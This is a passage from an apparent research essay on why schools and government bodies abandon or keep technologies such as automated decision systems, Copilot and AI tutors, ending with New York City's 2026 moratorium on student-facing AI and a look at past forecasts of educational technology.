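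Two other California districts stopped sending devices home with younger pupils. Fresno, which was spending $4 million a year on repairing and replacing laptops, told its 40,000 elementary pupils to return the ones they had at home, partly to save money. Simi Valley made its change because of repair costs and misuse. Both changes resemble parts of the Los Angeles policy, so some of the retreat there might have happened without the parents' campaign. To find out how much, researchers would need to compare many districts with devices of the same age, some with organised parents and some without.

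## Whether the lessons of schools hold for other public bodies

Schools are unusual workplaces in three ways. A teacher can close the classroom door and teach without the new technology, parents see the laptops their children bring home, and a school board can often leave a software contract within a few years. A benefits office may differ in all three ways. Its staff may be able to pay claims only through the computer system, and claimants may not know that software is assessing them. Hospitals and police forces also differ from schools in some of these ways.

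The five explanations may also apply to other public bodies, but their relative importance may differ. Outside education, researchers have mostly studied software that helps officials make decisions about people. Any differences from schools may therefore be due to the technology as much as to the type of institution.

### Cancelled government algorithms

Redden, Brand and colleagues looked for automated decision systems that governments had paused or cancelled in *Automating Public Services* (2022). In 2020 they asked researchers and civil society groups for examples and searched news reports and government documents. They found 61 cases in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, and studied 12 of them in detail. For each system they recorded every factor that had influenced the decision to pause or cancel it, with an average of about 2.4 factors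 per system.

| Factor in the decision | Systems, out of 61 |
|---|---|
| Government doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest from civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action, including new bans | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Procurement or ownership | 6 |
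| Supplier withdrew the system | 3 |
| Other | 5 |

Officials' doubts about whether the system did its job played a part in half the decisions, which supports the results view better than most school cases do. The German state of Baden-Württemberg, for example, invited outside experts to review its crime-prediction software and drew on their review when it decided to drop the software. Errors in these systems are also easier to spot than a lesson that teaches little. Robodebt, an Australian system for finding overpaid benefits, and a similar one in Michigan wrongly accused thousands of people, many of whom could show that the claim against them was false.

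Official reasons may be misleading or incomplete, though. An agency facing criticism may find it easier to say that a system didn't work than to admit that it was unfair. The list also has no entry for expired grants or budget cuts, although money problems may explain some of the doubts about effectiveness.

The 61 cases also can't be counted as 61 independent abandonments. Eighteen were bans or moratoriums that apparently came before any use, and only 31 systems had gone fully into use. In 16 cases, government agencies gave up facial recognition, often after the same arguments had spread from city to city. Nine of the 19 legal actions were bans passed by city councils, which are closer to politics than to lawsuits. Few governments published registers of the systems they used, so nobody could say how many had survived, and the survey can't show what share of systems were abandoned.

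Its histories do show that some harmful systems ended slowly. Robodebt ran for nearly four years despite critical reviews, press coverage and legal challenges, whereas American parents brought down inBloom, the pupil-data service, in little more than a year. Those parents already had schools and legislators to complain to. The people Robodebt targeted often had low incomes and had to prove that they owed nothing.

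### Why some systems are easier to stop

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) compared 40 campaigns against algorithms used by companies and governments. In 24 cases, at least one organisation had abandoned the algorithm. The researchers selected cases partly because they were well documented, so this proportion is a poor guide to how often campaigns succeed, and the differences between the cases are more useful.

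Consumer products were abandoned faster than systems that organisations used on people who might not know about them. Pittsburgh experimented with predictive policing for more than a year before a public report revealed it. Even once people knew about a system, challenging it in court took a long time and a lot of work. In Idaho, an algorithm cut people's home-care benefits, and their lawyers spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on expert advice to win a settlement.

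Dependence on a technology also mattered. Johnson and colleagues found that stand-alone products such as chatbots were much easier to abandon than algorithms that other processes relied on. Arkansas had used an algorithm to set the hours of home care for disabled people on Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people with low incomes. When a state court ruled against it, officials could not simply turn it off, because someone still had to decide how much care each person would get. They had to quickly develop a new way to assess people. Switching costs would produce this pattern, which resembles Los Angeles's decision to block pupils' AI but let older pupils keep their laptops.

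Campaigns also tended to remove a product from one place without ending its use elsewhere. A month after the Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, a predictive policing product, its maker renamed itself Geolitica. Public records showed that the company had contracts with dozens of American cities, so the Los Angeles decision did not end PredPol or predictive policing more broadly.

### Reasons that seldom reach the press

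Surveys of public controversies miss projects that organisations drop without publicity. Chappidi and Singh (2026) show how much this can matter in *To Build or Not to Build?*. They searched a public database of 2,109 incidents and controversies involving AI and other algorithms, and found 91 systems that companies or public bodies had abandoned. They then asked people who worked on AI systems about projects that their organisations had dropped or, in the respondents' view, should have dropped.

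Ethical concerns contributed to 81 of the 91 public cases, and a lack of resources to only four. Of the 17 cases from practitioners, only three involved ethical concerns, while nine involved a lack of resources and 14 involved difficulties in building or testing the system.

The practitioner survey had only 28 usable responses, and five of its 17 projects had gone ahead. Many of the others had ended before launch, when there was little for the public to object to. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that public records understate the role of budgets. A language model from Stanford University illustrates the problem. Critics had objected that it spread misinformation, but the university's spokesperson mentioned only the cost of keeping it running.

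Projects can also continue for reasons largely unrelated to performance. AlphaGalileo's *Generative AI projects persist in public administration* summarises research by Marta Choroszewicz and Antti Rannisto, who spent nearly a year and a half observing the development of an AI tool in Finland. The tool was meant to help benefits staff navigate complicated guidance, but its answers were not accurate or consistent enough. The team kept testing it, defended it with promises of efficiency and fairness, and described setbacks as learning. Eventually they said its success depended on whether staff had the right skills. American officials had made a similar complaint about teachers who left their projectors unused.

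This evidence comes from a single project whose tool was still in development, so it can't show how long a public body will pay for something that fails. It does suggest that legitimacy protects new technology in a benefits office as it does in a school. The office's claims specialists apparently had less influence than teachers, because the innovation team and its allies in management decided what the tool would become.

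### The NASSS framework

Researchers in health care have tried to bring these influences together in one scheme. Greenhalgh, Wherton and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Adoption*, proposed the NASSS framework, named after non-adoption, abandonment, scale-up, spread and sustainability. They wanted it to help predict whether a technology programme in health or social care would succeed, as well as to evaluate programmes already under way. It has seven domains:

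1. the illness or condition
2. the technology
3. the value proposition, or what the technology is worth and to whom
4. the people who are supposed to use it
5. the organisation
6. the wider system of law, regulation and policy
7. how the technology and the organisation adapt to each other over time

An assessor rates each domain as simple, complicated or complex. A simple domain has few parts and behaves predictably. A complicated domain has many parts but is still largely predictable. The parts of a complex domain affect each other in ways that nobody can foresee. On this reasoning, a programme with several complex domains should be much less likely to spread or last.

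The scheme is easy to apply to school technologies. An overhead projector would be rated simple in nearly every domain. South Korea's AI textbooks combined untested software with divided teachers, rushed publishers and a hostile legislature, so an assessor would probably have rated several domains complex. But anyone making these ratings today already knows what happened to both technologies, and explanations based on fit have the same problem.

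Most of the work with NASSS does little to solve this problem, because it doesn't establish how accurate the framework's predictions are. Greenhalgh, Wherton and colleagues (2018), in *Analysing the role of complexity in explaining the fortunes of technology programmes*, first applied it to six programmes they had studied closely. *The NASSS framework for ex post theorisation of technology-supported change in healthcare* used it to explain a programme afterwards. *A Patient-Driven Mobile Health Innovation in Cystic Fibrosis Care* used it to explain why adoption differed between nine clinics, and credited it with "surface validity", which means roughly that it looks sensible.

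Testing whether NASSS can forecast survival would require independent assessors to rate, say, 50 programmes before launch and publish the ratings. Five years later, researchers could check whether the ratings had done better than a simple base rate. Until someone does this, NASSS is best used as a checklist. Forecasters can use it to remember to ask about regulation or staff, but not to estimate a probability or decide which domain matters most when domains conflict.

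### Old government software

Governments also own many systems they would like to abandon but can't. GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, examined 16 critical federal technology projects, most of them meant to replace or modernise old systems. It found that many were at high risk from security threats, technical problems or overspending. An Air Force command-and-control system from the 1970s was still in use in 2016. In Britain, the government department responsible for digital services called replacing outdated systems "our most urgent task", according to Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026).

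This is better evidence of lock-in than most of the school cases. American schools may have kept buying Texas Instruments calculators because they liked them, but a government that is paying for a replacement has shown that it wants to switch. Budgets also contribute to lock-in, because a replacement requires a large sum at once, while an agency can pay for repairs year by year.

How hard a system is to remove depends largely on what it does. If a council switches off a tool that scores families for risk, social workers still have their case files and the authority to decide. But before an agency switches off a system that holds its records, it has to move every record, reproduce rules that may exist only in the old code, and reconnect all the other systems that draw on the data, while continuing to pay people.

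Small errors become serious at this scale. If a benefits agency moved the records of two million claimants and got 0.5% of them wrong, 10,000 people would get the wrong payment, possibly all in the same week. The agency can reduce the risk by running the old and new systems together, but it must then pay for both. An official who postpones the move avoids a visible disaster, while the cost of keeping the old system is spread over many years and several successors.

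Schools and colleges also depend on some systems to operate, which probably helped PowerSchool survive its data theft. So the difference between a projector and a benefits system is less about who owns them than about what would stop working without them.

### AI assistants for civil servants

Recent trials of AI assistants provide a further test of the explanations. These assistants seem more like classroom equipment, because most office workers can do without them and many organisations started with temporary licences. The British trials used Microsoft 365 Copilot, which is built into programs such as Outlook, Word and Teams and can summarise meetings or draft emails.

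The UK Government's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* reports a trial in which 12 government organisations gave licences to 20,000 staff. Users reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, but the trial had no comparison group. *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), from the Department for Work and Pensions, compared survey answers from 1,716 users with those from 2,535 colleagues without licences, adjusting for their jobs and their attitudes to AI. It estimated a saving of 19 minutes a day, about 4% of a seven-and-a-half-hour day.

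Even this figure depends on people's own estimates, and the department did not allocate licences at random, so keener staff may have been more likely to get them. The trial also covered only central office staff, so it can't show whether Copilot would help in a Jobcentre, where staff deal with claimants.

The Department for Business and Trade was more sceptical about the value of the time saved. In the pilot described in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), it gave out 1,000 licences and asked users to record their tasks in a diary, which 32% returned. The evaluators counted time as lost if someone did a task only because they had Copilot, or didn't use its output. They found small time savings on most tasks, although scheduling meetings and generating images took longer. Satisfaction was high, at 72%, but the evaluators found no evidence that the department had become more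 productive.

What happened next varied:

- The Department for Work and Pensions gave all its staff the free version of Copilot in April 2025, a month after the trial ended. This version can't search the department's own data.
- The Department for Business and Trade still provided Copilot in June 2026, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Department for Business and Trade* (2026). The answer did not specify whether this meant the paid version.
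- NHS England extended Copilot to 505,000 staff in June 2026, after a trial with 30,000 people had reported savings of 43 minutes a day, as Constantin (2026), in *NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff*, reports.

AI assistants have stayed in use in public bodies after their first trials, but it is less clear whether good results are the reason. NHS England expanded its use after a favourable finding, as would be expected if results drove the decision. The Department for Business and Trade kept some form of Copilot without evidence of higher productivity, perhaps because staff liked it or because the free version cost little to keep.

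Tools that the British government had built itself did worse. Redbox, an assistant for summarising documents and drafting text, had more than 6,000 users when its developers retired it in December 2025. By May 2026 the government had also closed Parlex, which searched parliamentary debates, along with a chatbot for Citizens Advice advisers and a support tool for pharmacists. The minister, Ian Murray, wrote that the pilots had shown how AI could make work more efficient, but that widely available products had overtaken several of them. He wanted the pilots' expert teams to work on public services instead.

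These tools were abandoned despite good results. Their developers' time had become more valuable elsewhere, which fits the budget view, and a stand-alone assistant was easy to drop. Copilot had the advantage of being built into software that departments already used. Switching costs normally protect old products, but here they probably helped a new one from the same supplier.

Redbox survived only at the Department for Business and Trade. *From Redbox to DBT Assist* (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026) explains that the department had spent two years adapting its own version for staff who handle sensitive material, and kept it under the name DBT Assist. A forecaster could reasonably have expected this exception, because the department's staff had helped to define the need that this version met.

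Civil servants also use AI that their departments have not officially adopted. *Why we need a Scaling State* (Hill, 2026) reports a 2025 survey of 1,265 civil servants, in which 30% used AI at work. Of those, 59% at least sometimes used tools that their department had not provided. This differs from the schools, which had machines that went unused. Because some civil servants already use other tools, cancelling a department's contract may end official adoption without reducing use very much.

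### Which factors carry over

Of the lessons from schools, the one about switching costs applies best to other public bodies, where those costs are often higher. An institution can gauge them by asking who could not do their job the next morning if the technology disappeared. Hardly anyone needs an assistant that drafts emails to do their job, but if the system that pays benefits disappeared, nearly all staff would be unable to work and claimants would go without money.

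Politics and legitimacy also matter in other public bodies, but different people are involved. Courts, auditors, journalists and civil liberties groups play much of the role that parents play in school disputes. They tend to act later, because they first have to discover that a system exists. A contested system is therefore likely to last longer in a benefits office than in a school, unless the law requires the agency to disclose it.

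How well a tool fits daily work affects whether it lasts wherever staff can do the job without it. A civil servant can ignore Copilot as easily as a teacher can ignore a projector. But fit doesn't reliably predict whether a system survives when staff must use it to process a claim, since they will keep using it however much they dislike it. Quiet refusal explains much of the history of classroom technology, but it is possible only in schools and other workplaces where professionals control their own methods.

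Budgets probably matter about as much in other public bodies as in schools, although there is less evidence because quiet cancellations seldom leave a public record. The sharp drop after a federal equipment grant ends is more typical of American schools. In central government, a project may instead end when ministers move its staff to more urgent work.

Results seem to have more influence outside schools when a mistake harms a particular person who can prove it. A wrongly accused claimant can go to court, but a pupil who learned little from a laptop has no comparable remedy. Results seem to have less influence when they show only ordinary efficiency gains. American cities adopted proven improvements to their letters only slightly more often than unproven ones, and British ministers closed AI tools that they considered successful.

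## Whether AI will follow the earlier pattern

Generative AI, which produces text, images or other material on request, has reached schools with promises much like those promoters once made for film and television. Whether it meets the same fate probably depends on the use. New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest American school districts, have restricted *student-facing AI* (generative AI that pupils themselves use) but still allow teachers to plan lessons with AI.

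### The case for continuity

New York City was much more enthusiastic about AI in schools than the evidence justified. Its public school system blocked ChatGPT in January 2023, unblocked it in May, and ran an AI teaching assistant for algebra from August to December. It also announced that it wanted to be "a global leader" in AI for schools. Three years later, the city barred most of its pupils from using generative AI in class. The mayor defended the ban by citing a lack of independent studies, so no new finding about learning caused the reversal.

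Classroom use is also uneven. In an NPR/Ipsos poll of 545 American teachers in April and May 2026, 56% said their pupils didn't use AI in class at all in an average week, while 14% said their pupils used it on all five days (Ipsos, 2026). On these figures, that 14% of teachers account for 57% of the classroom days on which pupils used AI. Cuban found a similar split for film, radio and early classroom computers. But ChatGPT was less than four years old at the time of the poll, whereas film still had few serious users after about three decades.

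Public support has weakened too. Education Week reports that in a June 2025 poll of 1,005 adults, 49% supported teachers using AI to prepare lessons, down from 62% a year earlier. Support for letting pupils use it to prepare homework fell from 43% to 38%, though sampling error could explain much of that drop. In April 2026, a coalition led by the non-profit Fairplay called for a five-year pause on all student-facing generative AI in schools, according to K-12 Dive.

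Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give a more general reason to expect slow change. They consider AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than the models' abilities will. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. Similarly, a better AI tutor doesn't shorten the syllabus, change the state examination or give a teacher time to rebuild a course.

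This argument is about speed, so it supports slow adoption better than abandonment. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet, both of which schools eventually took up and kept. In an article announcing a new research organisation, Kapoor and colleagues also criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed, and call for those institutions to reform. The article sets out the organisation's premises but does not test them. The slow uptake of classroom computers fits their view fairly well.

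### The case for a break

People who expect a different outcome argue that AI is harder to ignore than film was. Film reached pupils only if a school bought a projector and a teacher chose to use it, whereas pupils and teachers can use AI that no school has bought, and suppliers add it to software that schools already own. A single AI product can draft a worksheet, translate a letter and explain an equation. AI also improves so quickly that a school's good reasons for rejecting it one year may no longer apply the next.

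If these differences matter, schools could keep using AI even where boards vote against it. But all four have precedents, so it is worth checking how much each one changes what schools do.

### Use without a purchase

Pupils quickly started using AI without waiting for their schools. The Pew Research Center reported in January 2025 that 26% of American teenagers had used ChatGPT for schoolwork, twice the share of a year earlier. RAND, which asked about AI in general, found that 54% of students and 53% of English, mathematics and science teachers used it for school in 2025. Both figures rose by more than 15 percentage points within about two years.

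Teachers' private use of AI is less new. Like home computers in the 1990s, AI has so far helped teachers more with preparation than in class. According to Ipsos' *Teachers concerned about the impact of AI on students’ critical thinking*, 62% of teachers use AI for their work, and 54% use it at least weekly for planning or administration, but only 23% use it weekly during lessons.

Pupils' use of AI is a bigger change because it affects lessons even in schools that have never adopted it. About 40% of teachers in the same poll now require more work by hand or in class, according to CSBA's *Survey details use and opinions of AI among educators*. Teachers who ignored film never had to redesign homework because of it. A closer precedent is Photomath, an app from the late 2010s that solved mathematics problems from photographs and showed the steps. Jabari Brisport, a state senator and former mathematics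 teacher, recalled in the transcript of the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels* (2026) that New York's education department gave teachers no guidance on the app.

Teachers who distrust pupils' use of AI often use it themselves. In the Ipsos poll, 55% of teachers thought pupils mostly used AI as a shortcut to avoid work, and 62% used it for their own work, so at least 17% must belong to both groups.

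Some of the other 38% have presumably refused to use AI on principle, but others may be waiting for permission or training. Only 18% of teachers in a separate Gallup poll had received formal guidance from administrators on how to use it, according to Semafor's *Teachers aren't getting formal guidance on AI, poll finds* (2026). To find out how many are refusing, researchers would need to ask non-users for their reasons and check whether they still weren't using AI a year or two after receiving an approved tool and training.

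Unofficial use makes AI much harder for a school to ignore, but it doesn't determine whether the school will adopt it. A school whose pupils write essays with a chatbot at home could respond by buying a supervised tool, or by going back to pen and paper.

### One product for many tasks

Computers could also do many things, but they were slow to become part of most lessons. AI is easier to start using because most schools already have the devices, and a teacher can try it on a task that doesn't involve pupils.

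There is good evidence that it helps with such tasks. In December 2024, the Education Endowment Foundation, an English charity, published a trial in which 259 science teachers in 68 secondary schools planned lessons for pupils aged 11 to 13. Some used ChatGPT with a guide, and the others used no generative AI. The ChatGPT group spent 31% less time planning, a saving of about 25 minutes a week. A panel that compared samples of the lesson materials found no noticeable difference in quality. If the fit view is right, teachers will keep using this kind of tool.

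AI can also support the adult during a lesson. In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran a trial with about 900 human tutors and 1,800 pupils working by text chat. Tutors assigned to the AI tool got suggestions for what to write next. Their pupils were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, and the gain was 9 points for pupils of the lowest-rated tutors. Because the pupils never dealt with the AI directly, a ban on student-facing AI would not necessarily affect this kind of tutoring.

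The American Federation of Teachers, a large teachers' union, treats teachers' use of AI differently from students' use. In May 2026 its president, Randi Weingarten, called for a ban on AI tools for elementary pupils. At the time, the union was running an academy that aims to train a tenth of the country's teachers in AI by 2030, as part of a $23 million partnership with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to K-12 Dive. AI for teachers therefore has organised potential defenders inside schools, which South Korea's AI textbooks lacked. AI for students has the support of suppliers and some teachers, but organised groups of parents oppose it.

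### Trials of AI tutoring

Whether AI for students is worth defending depends largely on what pupils can do when they no longer have it. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports a test of this with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. In four mathematics sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised, and then they took an exam without any help. The researchers assigned each class to practise with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, a version that teachers had helped design, or only books and notes. The redesigned version gave hints and was supposed to withhold the answer.

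On the practice work, pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, and pupils with the redesigned one scored 127% higher. In the exam, however, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI, while those who had used the redesigned one did about as well as pupils who had never had AI. A school that judged either chatbot by practice scores would have thought it a great success.

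Other trials have found gains that lasted at least until a test taken without AI. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone et al., 2025) evaluated a six-week after-school programme in Nigeria in which secondary pupils practised English with Microsoft Copilot under a teacher's supervision. Pupils offered a place scored 0.23 standard deviations higher in English on a written test than the comparison group. The comparison group had no extra sessions, so the trial can't separate the effect of the AI from that of additional supervised study.

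*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin et al., 2025) avoided that problem by comparing two ways of teaching the same material. In a Harvard physics course, 194 students took one lesson with an AI tutor at home and another in an interactive class. Half used the tutor in the first week and the other half in the second. Students learned more from the tutor, by an estimated 0.73 to 1.3 standard deviations, and typically spent less time on it. These effects are very large, but the students took the test right after each lesson, and Harvard undergraduates are unusually good at studying alone.

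These trials used models from 2023 and 2024, which developers have since replaced with much stronger ones. People who expect AI to break from the earlier pattern can reasonably argue that the older models' mistakes are weak evidence about today's products. The Turkish result is harder to dismiss, because many pupils there asked the ordinary chatbot for answers, and a more accurate chatbot would give them even less reason to work problems out. Stronger models could still help if designers use them to keep pupils thinking, as the Harvard tutor's designers tried to do.

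Evidence also has less influence on schools' decisions when a product improves quickly. A trial can easily take two years from design to publication, and the supplier may change the product several times in that period. Officials can then dismiss a result they dislike as outdated, whether or not it favors the tool.

### AI inside existing software

Schools can also acquire AI without choosing it. Google's chatbot Gemini is preinstalled on many New York pupils' Chromebooks and can appear when they run an ordinary search, according to Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026). *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026) lists generative features in Canva, PowerPoint, translation tools and programs that read text aloud. Victor Lee, a Stanford education professor, told Klein that it may be impossible to simply switch off generative AI for whole schools.

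Switching costs protect AI features built into products that schools already use, even though few lessons depend on those features. A district that dislikes the AI in its search engine is unlikely to give up its laptops to avoid it. Switching costs also protected Copilot in the British civil service.

A large customer may be able to keep the software and have the AI removed. Kelly Clancy, a New York parent who founded Parents for AI Caution in Educational Spaces, told Klein that restrictions would push companies to remove their worst features. New York City has begun to test this on a large scale.

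### New York City's moratorium

On 2 September 2026, eight days before term began, Mayor Zohran Mamdani and the schools chancellor, Kamar Samuels, announced a one-year moratorium on student-facing generative AI up to eighth grade. It covers nearly 600,000 pupils, about two-thirds of enrolment, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). The city also banned companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner, in every grade. The table is based on New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*, which also sets limits on individual screens.

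| Grades | Student-facing generative AI | Individual screen use in class |
|---|---|---|
| Classes for two-year-olds to grade 2 | Not permitted | None |
| 3–5 | Not permitted | At most 30 minutes a day recommended |
| 6–8 | Not permitted | At most 45 minutes a day recommended |
| 9–12 | Approved pilots, career courses and AI literacy lessons | No limit |

Every high-school pupil in the city must take two 45-minute lessons a year on how AI works, its biases and its risks. Up to 50,000 of them, about 17%, may also join one of five pilots. One pilot uses Quill for 15 minutes a week to help pupils with close reading and using evidence in writing. Another uses Edia for 20 minutes a week, only in class, to coach pupils through mathematics problems. Each school may include at most five classes, and a trained teacher must supervise.

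Teachers may use AI to plan lessons, translate materials and draft messages. They may not use it to grade work, monitor behaviour or decide who moves up a grade or graduates. Qualified staff must write special education documents and provide counselling themselves. Samuels said the guidance for teachers had not changed since March.

The new policy greatly changed the rules for pupils from the city's March draft, which had accepted AI for tasks such as brainstorming and translation. Parents campaigned against the draft, 29 members of the City Council called it "flawed" in a letter, and a majority of the council endorsed a pause. Hidalgo (2026), in *NYC’s DOE AI Ban?*, credits the parents with forcing the new policy and writes that the March guidance restricted nothing. That seems too strong if the guidance already barred teachers from grading with AI.

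Mamdani said he had yet to see a study showing that AI benefited elementary or middle-school pupils, apart from research sponsored by AI companies. The Turkish, Nigerian and Harvard trials are consistent with his statement because their participants were older. But a lack of evidence that AI helps younger pupils doesn't show that it harms them. According to Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026), city officials also admitted that they had little hard data on AI use across about 1,600 schools, and they declined to release the results of a survey.

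The city may not learn much from the year either. A coalition of pupils, parents, educators, union partners and others is due to recommend a policy in April 2027. All the younger grades stopped at once, which leaves no similar schools in the city for comparison. High schools apply to join the pilots, so those taking part will probably be keener than the rest. By April, a pupil using Quill for 15 minutes a week will have used it for about seven hours at most. If more schools apply than the city can accept, it could choose among them by lottery and get a much better comparison at little cost.

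### What the exemptions show

The moratorium's exemptions suggest which uses schools can no longer easily give up. The clearest example is the exemption for pupils with disabilities. The city must by law provide any technology that a pupil's individual education plan requires, whatever its policy on AI or screens. Officials gave the example of eye-tracking software that pupils with severe cerebral palsy use to type. Such software need not involve generative AI, so the exemption shows that the law has entrenched assistive technology in general. An AI product could gain the same protection if a pupil's plan required it.

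Officials mentioned the Hello App, which the education department created for English learners to translate between teachers, pupils and parents. Without a translation tool, some of them might be unable to talk to each other until the school found an interpreter. This kind of daily dependence makes other public systems hard to remove.

Computerised testing has protected screens more clearly than it has protected AI. State testing begins in third grade, when New York also starts to allow individual devices, and pupils increasingly take the exams on computers. Chalkbeat reported that required reading and mathematics assessments were exempt from the AI ban. But the school system's policy page lists assessments as an exception only to the screen limits, and officials later flagged some assessment tools for their AI. Schools therefore have to keep computers for testing but may still have to turn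 off a test's generative features.

The city allowed AI in career courses because some jobs now require AI skills, which reflects what employers may expect more than what schools depend on. Teachers' planning is probably the use of generative AI closest to becoming entrenched, since officials still allowed it after sharply changing the rules for pupils. But their permission is weak evidence that schools depend on it. Officials may have allowed it because few parents object, or because they could hardly stop teachers from planning with AI at home.

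### Objections and changes since September

Some critics think the ban will take useful tools away from the pupils who need them most. Janice Jackson, a former head of Chicago's public schools, told Axios that technology had many benefits for pupils with special needs and those learning English, and said, "We shouldn't throw that out." New York's exemptions partly address this objection, though they do less for pupils who would benefit from a tool but have no formal plan and are not learning English.

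Richard Buery, a former deputy mayor who runs the anti-poverty Robin Hood Foundation, opposed a blanket ban through middle school. He said that educators were already using technology to create lessons for parents to use at home and to get faster feedback on classwork. Teachers can probably keep creating those lessons, since they may still plan with AI. Using AI for feedback may conflict with the ban on AI grading, depending on what the school system counts as grading.

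Michael Mulgrew, president of the city's teachers' union, worried that schools and individual teachers would have to work out for themselves whether their software broke the rules. He had reason to worry, because the mayor had announced that the city would discontinue 38 products or disable their AI without naming the products. Chalkbeat obtained the list only in October, after more than a month of requests. The list included widely used reading and mathematics curricula and a chatbot the education department had developed itself, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC barred 38 AI tools in schools* (2026).

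Several suppliers said that their products contained no AI of the prohibited kind and that they did not know why the city had flagged them. In a similar disagreement in September, a city adviser said that the publisher Houghton Mifflin Harcourt would turn off the AI in its products, while the company said that its elementary reading curriculum had no student-facing AI to turn off. Such disagreements about which products contain AI make it hard for a city to measure its adoption of AI.

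By late October, though, a few companies said they had disabled their AI features and received approval to continue. This supports Clancy's argument about the influence of large customers. It also suggests that switching costs helped the products survive but did little to protect their AI features, since hundreds of schools may rely on a reading curriculum that is hard to replace in September, but the company can easily turn off its chatbot.

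The city also changed how schools buy software. After freezing new education purchases for nearly two months, it now sends requests under $25,000 through an additional review by its technology, legal and contracts staff. The mayor's office promised that reviews would consider evidence of a product's effect on teaching, but the main approval process currently covers only privacy and security. The school system says it is still developing the ability to judge whether products work.

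### Three outcomes that can diverge

The claim that New York has banned AI describes only part of official adoption. Unofficial use and the use of AI built into other products can rise or fall separately.

| Outcome | What it covers | New York City in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Official adoption | AI that the school system buys or authorises | Barred for pupils up to grade 8, limited in high school, allowed for teachers' planning |
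| Unofficial use | AI that pupils or staff use without authorisation | Continuing, but with no published measure |
| Embedded AI | AI features in software bought mainly for another purpose | Suppliers switching off some features, with disputes over which products have them |

The ban could even increase unofficial use, if pupils who lose a supervised tool at school turn to an ordinary chatbot at home. The Turkish trial suggests this would leave them worse off, since the ordinary chatbot caused the harm in that trial. Nobody has yet shown that pupils respond this way, and the many who already used chatbots for homework may carry on as before.

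Embedded AI can spread without anyone intending to use it. A district could cancel all its AI contracts, and its pupils could still read AI summaries above their search results. It could also pay for office software with AI features that hardly any teachers use, which would be a new form of disuse. Sales figures would then overstate how much the district uses AI, and a list of its AI contracts would leave out the search summaries.

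The official adoption of student-facing AI is most likely to follow the earlier pattern, because the evidence for these tools is mixed, organised parents oppose them, and few lessons depend on them. Teachers are much less likely to abandon AI for planning, because it saves them time and they don't need a school board's support to use it. Officials have even less control over pupils' use of AI for homework. If New York lifts its moratorium in 2027, official adoption could rise by hundreds of thousands of pupils at once, with little immediate change in how much those pupils use AI.

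## How to forecast AI adoption in public institutions

People have been forecasting technology's effects on schools for more than a century, and some of their forecasts are specific enough to check. The best-known ones are remembered because they failed, so they are a biased sample. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* notes that writers argue for or against the feasibility of long-range forecasting by listing a few forecasts that came true or a few that failed badly. We therefore can't use Edison's forecast about film to estimate how often forecasters are wrong, but we can still learn from how it failed.

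### Edison and Christensen

Edison told McClure's magazine in November 1922 that film would largely replace textbooks "in a few years". Muninn's *Thomas Edison's Education Predictions* (2025) collects his other forecasts. In July 1913 he said that the school system would change completely within ten years. In February 1925 he again expected textbooks to lose their leading place within ten years, which moved his deadline from 1923 to 1935.

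Some people who wanted film in schools already found this embarrassing. The Educational Screen, a magazine about film in education, called his earlier forecast a "pompous absurdity" in its first volume and preferred a newer interview in which he put educational film "about ten years from now, maybe".

Edison based his predictions about schools on what film could do. In 1911 he planned to rent schools a set of films for $8 a week, and pointed out that $8 wouldn't hire much of a teacher. But a school that rented the films still had to pay its teachers, so film was an extra cost. He also hoped to sell the films, so he had a financial reason to be optimistic.

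Clayton Christensen, a Harvard Business School professor who studied how cheap new products displace established ones, had better data. In *Disrupting Class* (2008), he and two co-authors predicted that half of American high-school courses would be online by 2019. They fitted an S-shaped curve to figures for 2000 to 2007 (Education Week, 2008). About 1% of courses were online in 2007, a 22-fold increase since 2000, and they expected 10% within six years (THE Journal, *Half of High School Classes Could Be Online by 2019*, 2008).

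It is hard to say how wrong the forecasters were. Five years after the book, they wrote in Education Next's *Data Support Disruption Theory As Online, Blended Learning Grow* that there was too little trustworthy data to check the prediction. They also said it covered courses delivered online "in some form or fashion", which could include a great deal. Watson (2019), in *Disrupting Class got the numbers wrong but the theory right*, called the prediction a failure. Arnett (2020), in *Has online learning really disrupted K–12 education in the US?*, thought it was on target but agreed that nobody had collected the data.

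Arnett, who works at an institute named after Christensen, relied on a survey in which 65% of teachers said they taught with digital tools every day, which they could do without teaching an online course. In another survey he cites, 96% of teachers said their schools used technology to personalise learning, yet 60% of educators rarely or never used adaptive software to let pupils work at their own pace. Arnett himself concludes that schools bought new materials but largely kept conventional teaching.

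His article appeared on 5 March 2020, and schools closed later that month. If the forecast had been for 2020, it might well have come true for a reason unrelated to the theory behind it.

### The Horizon Reports

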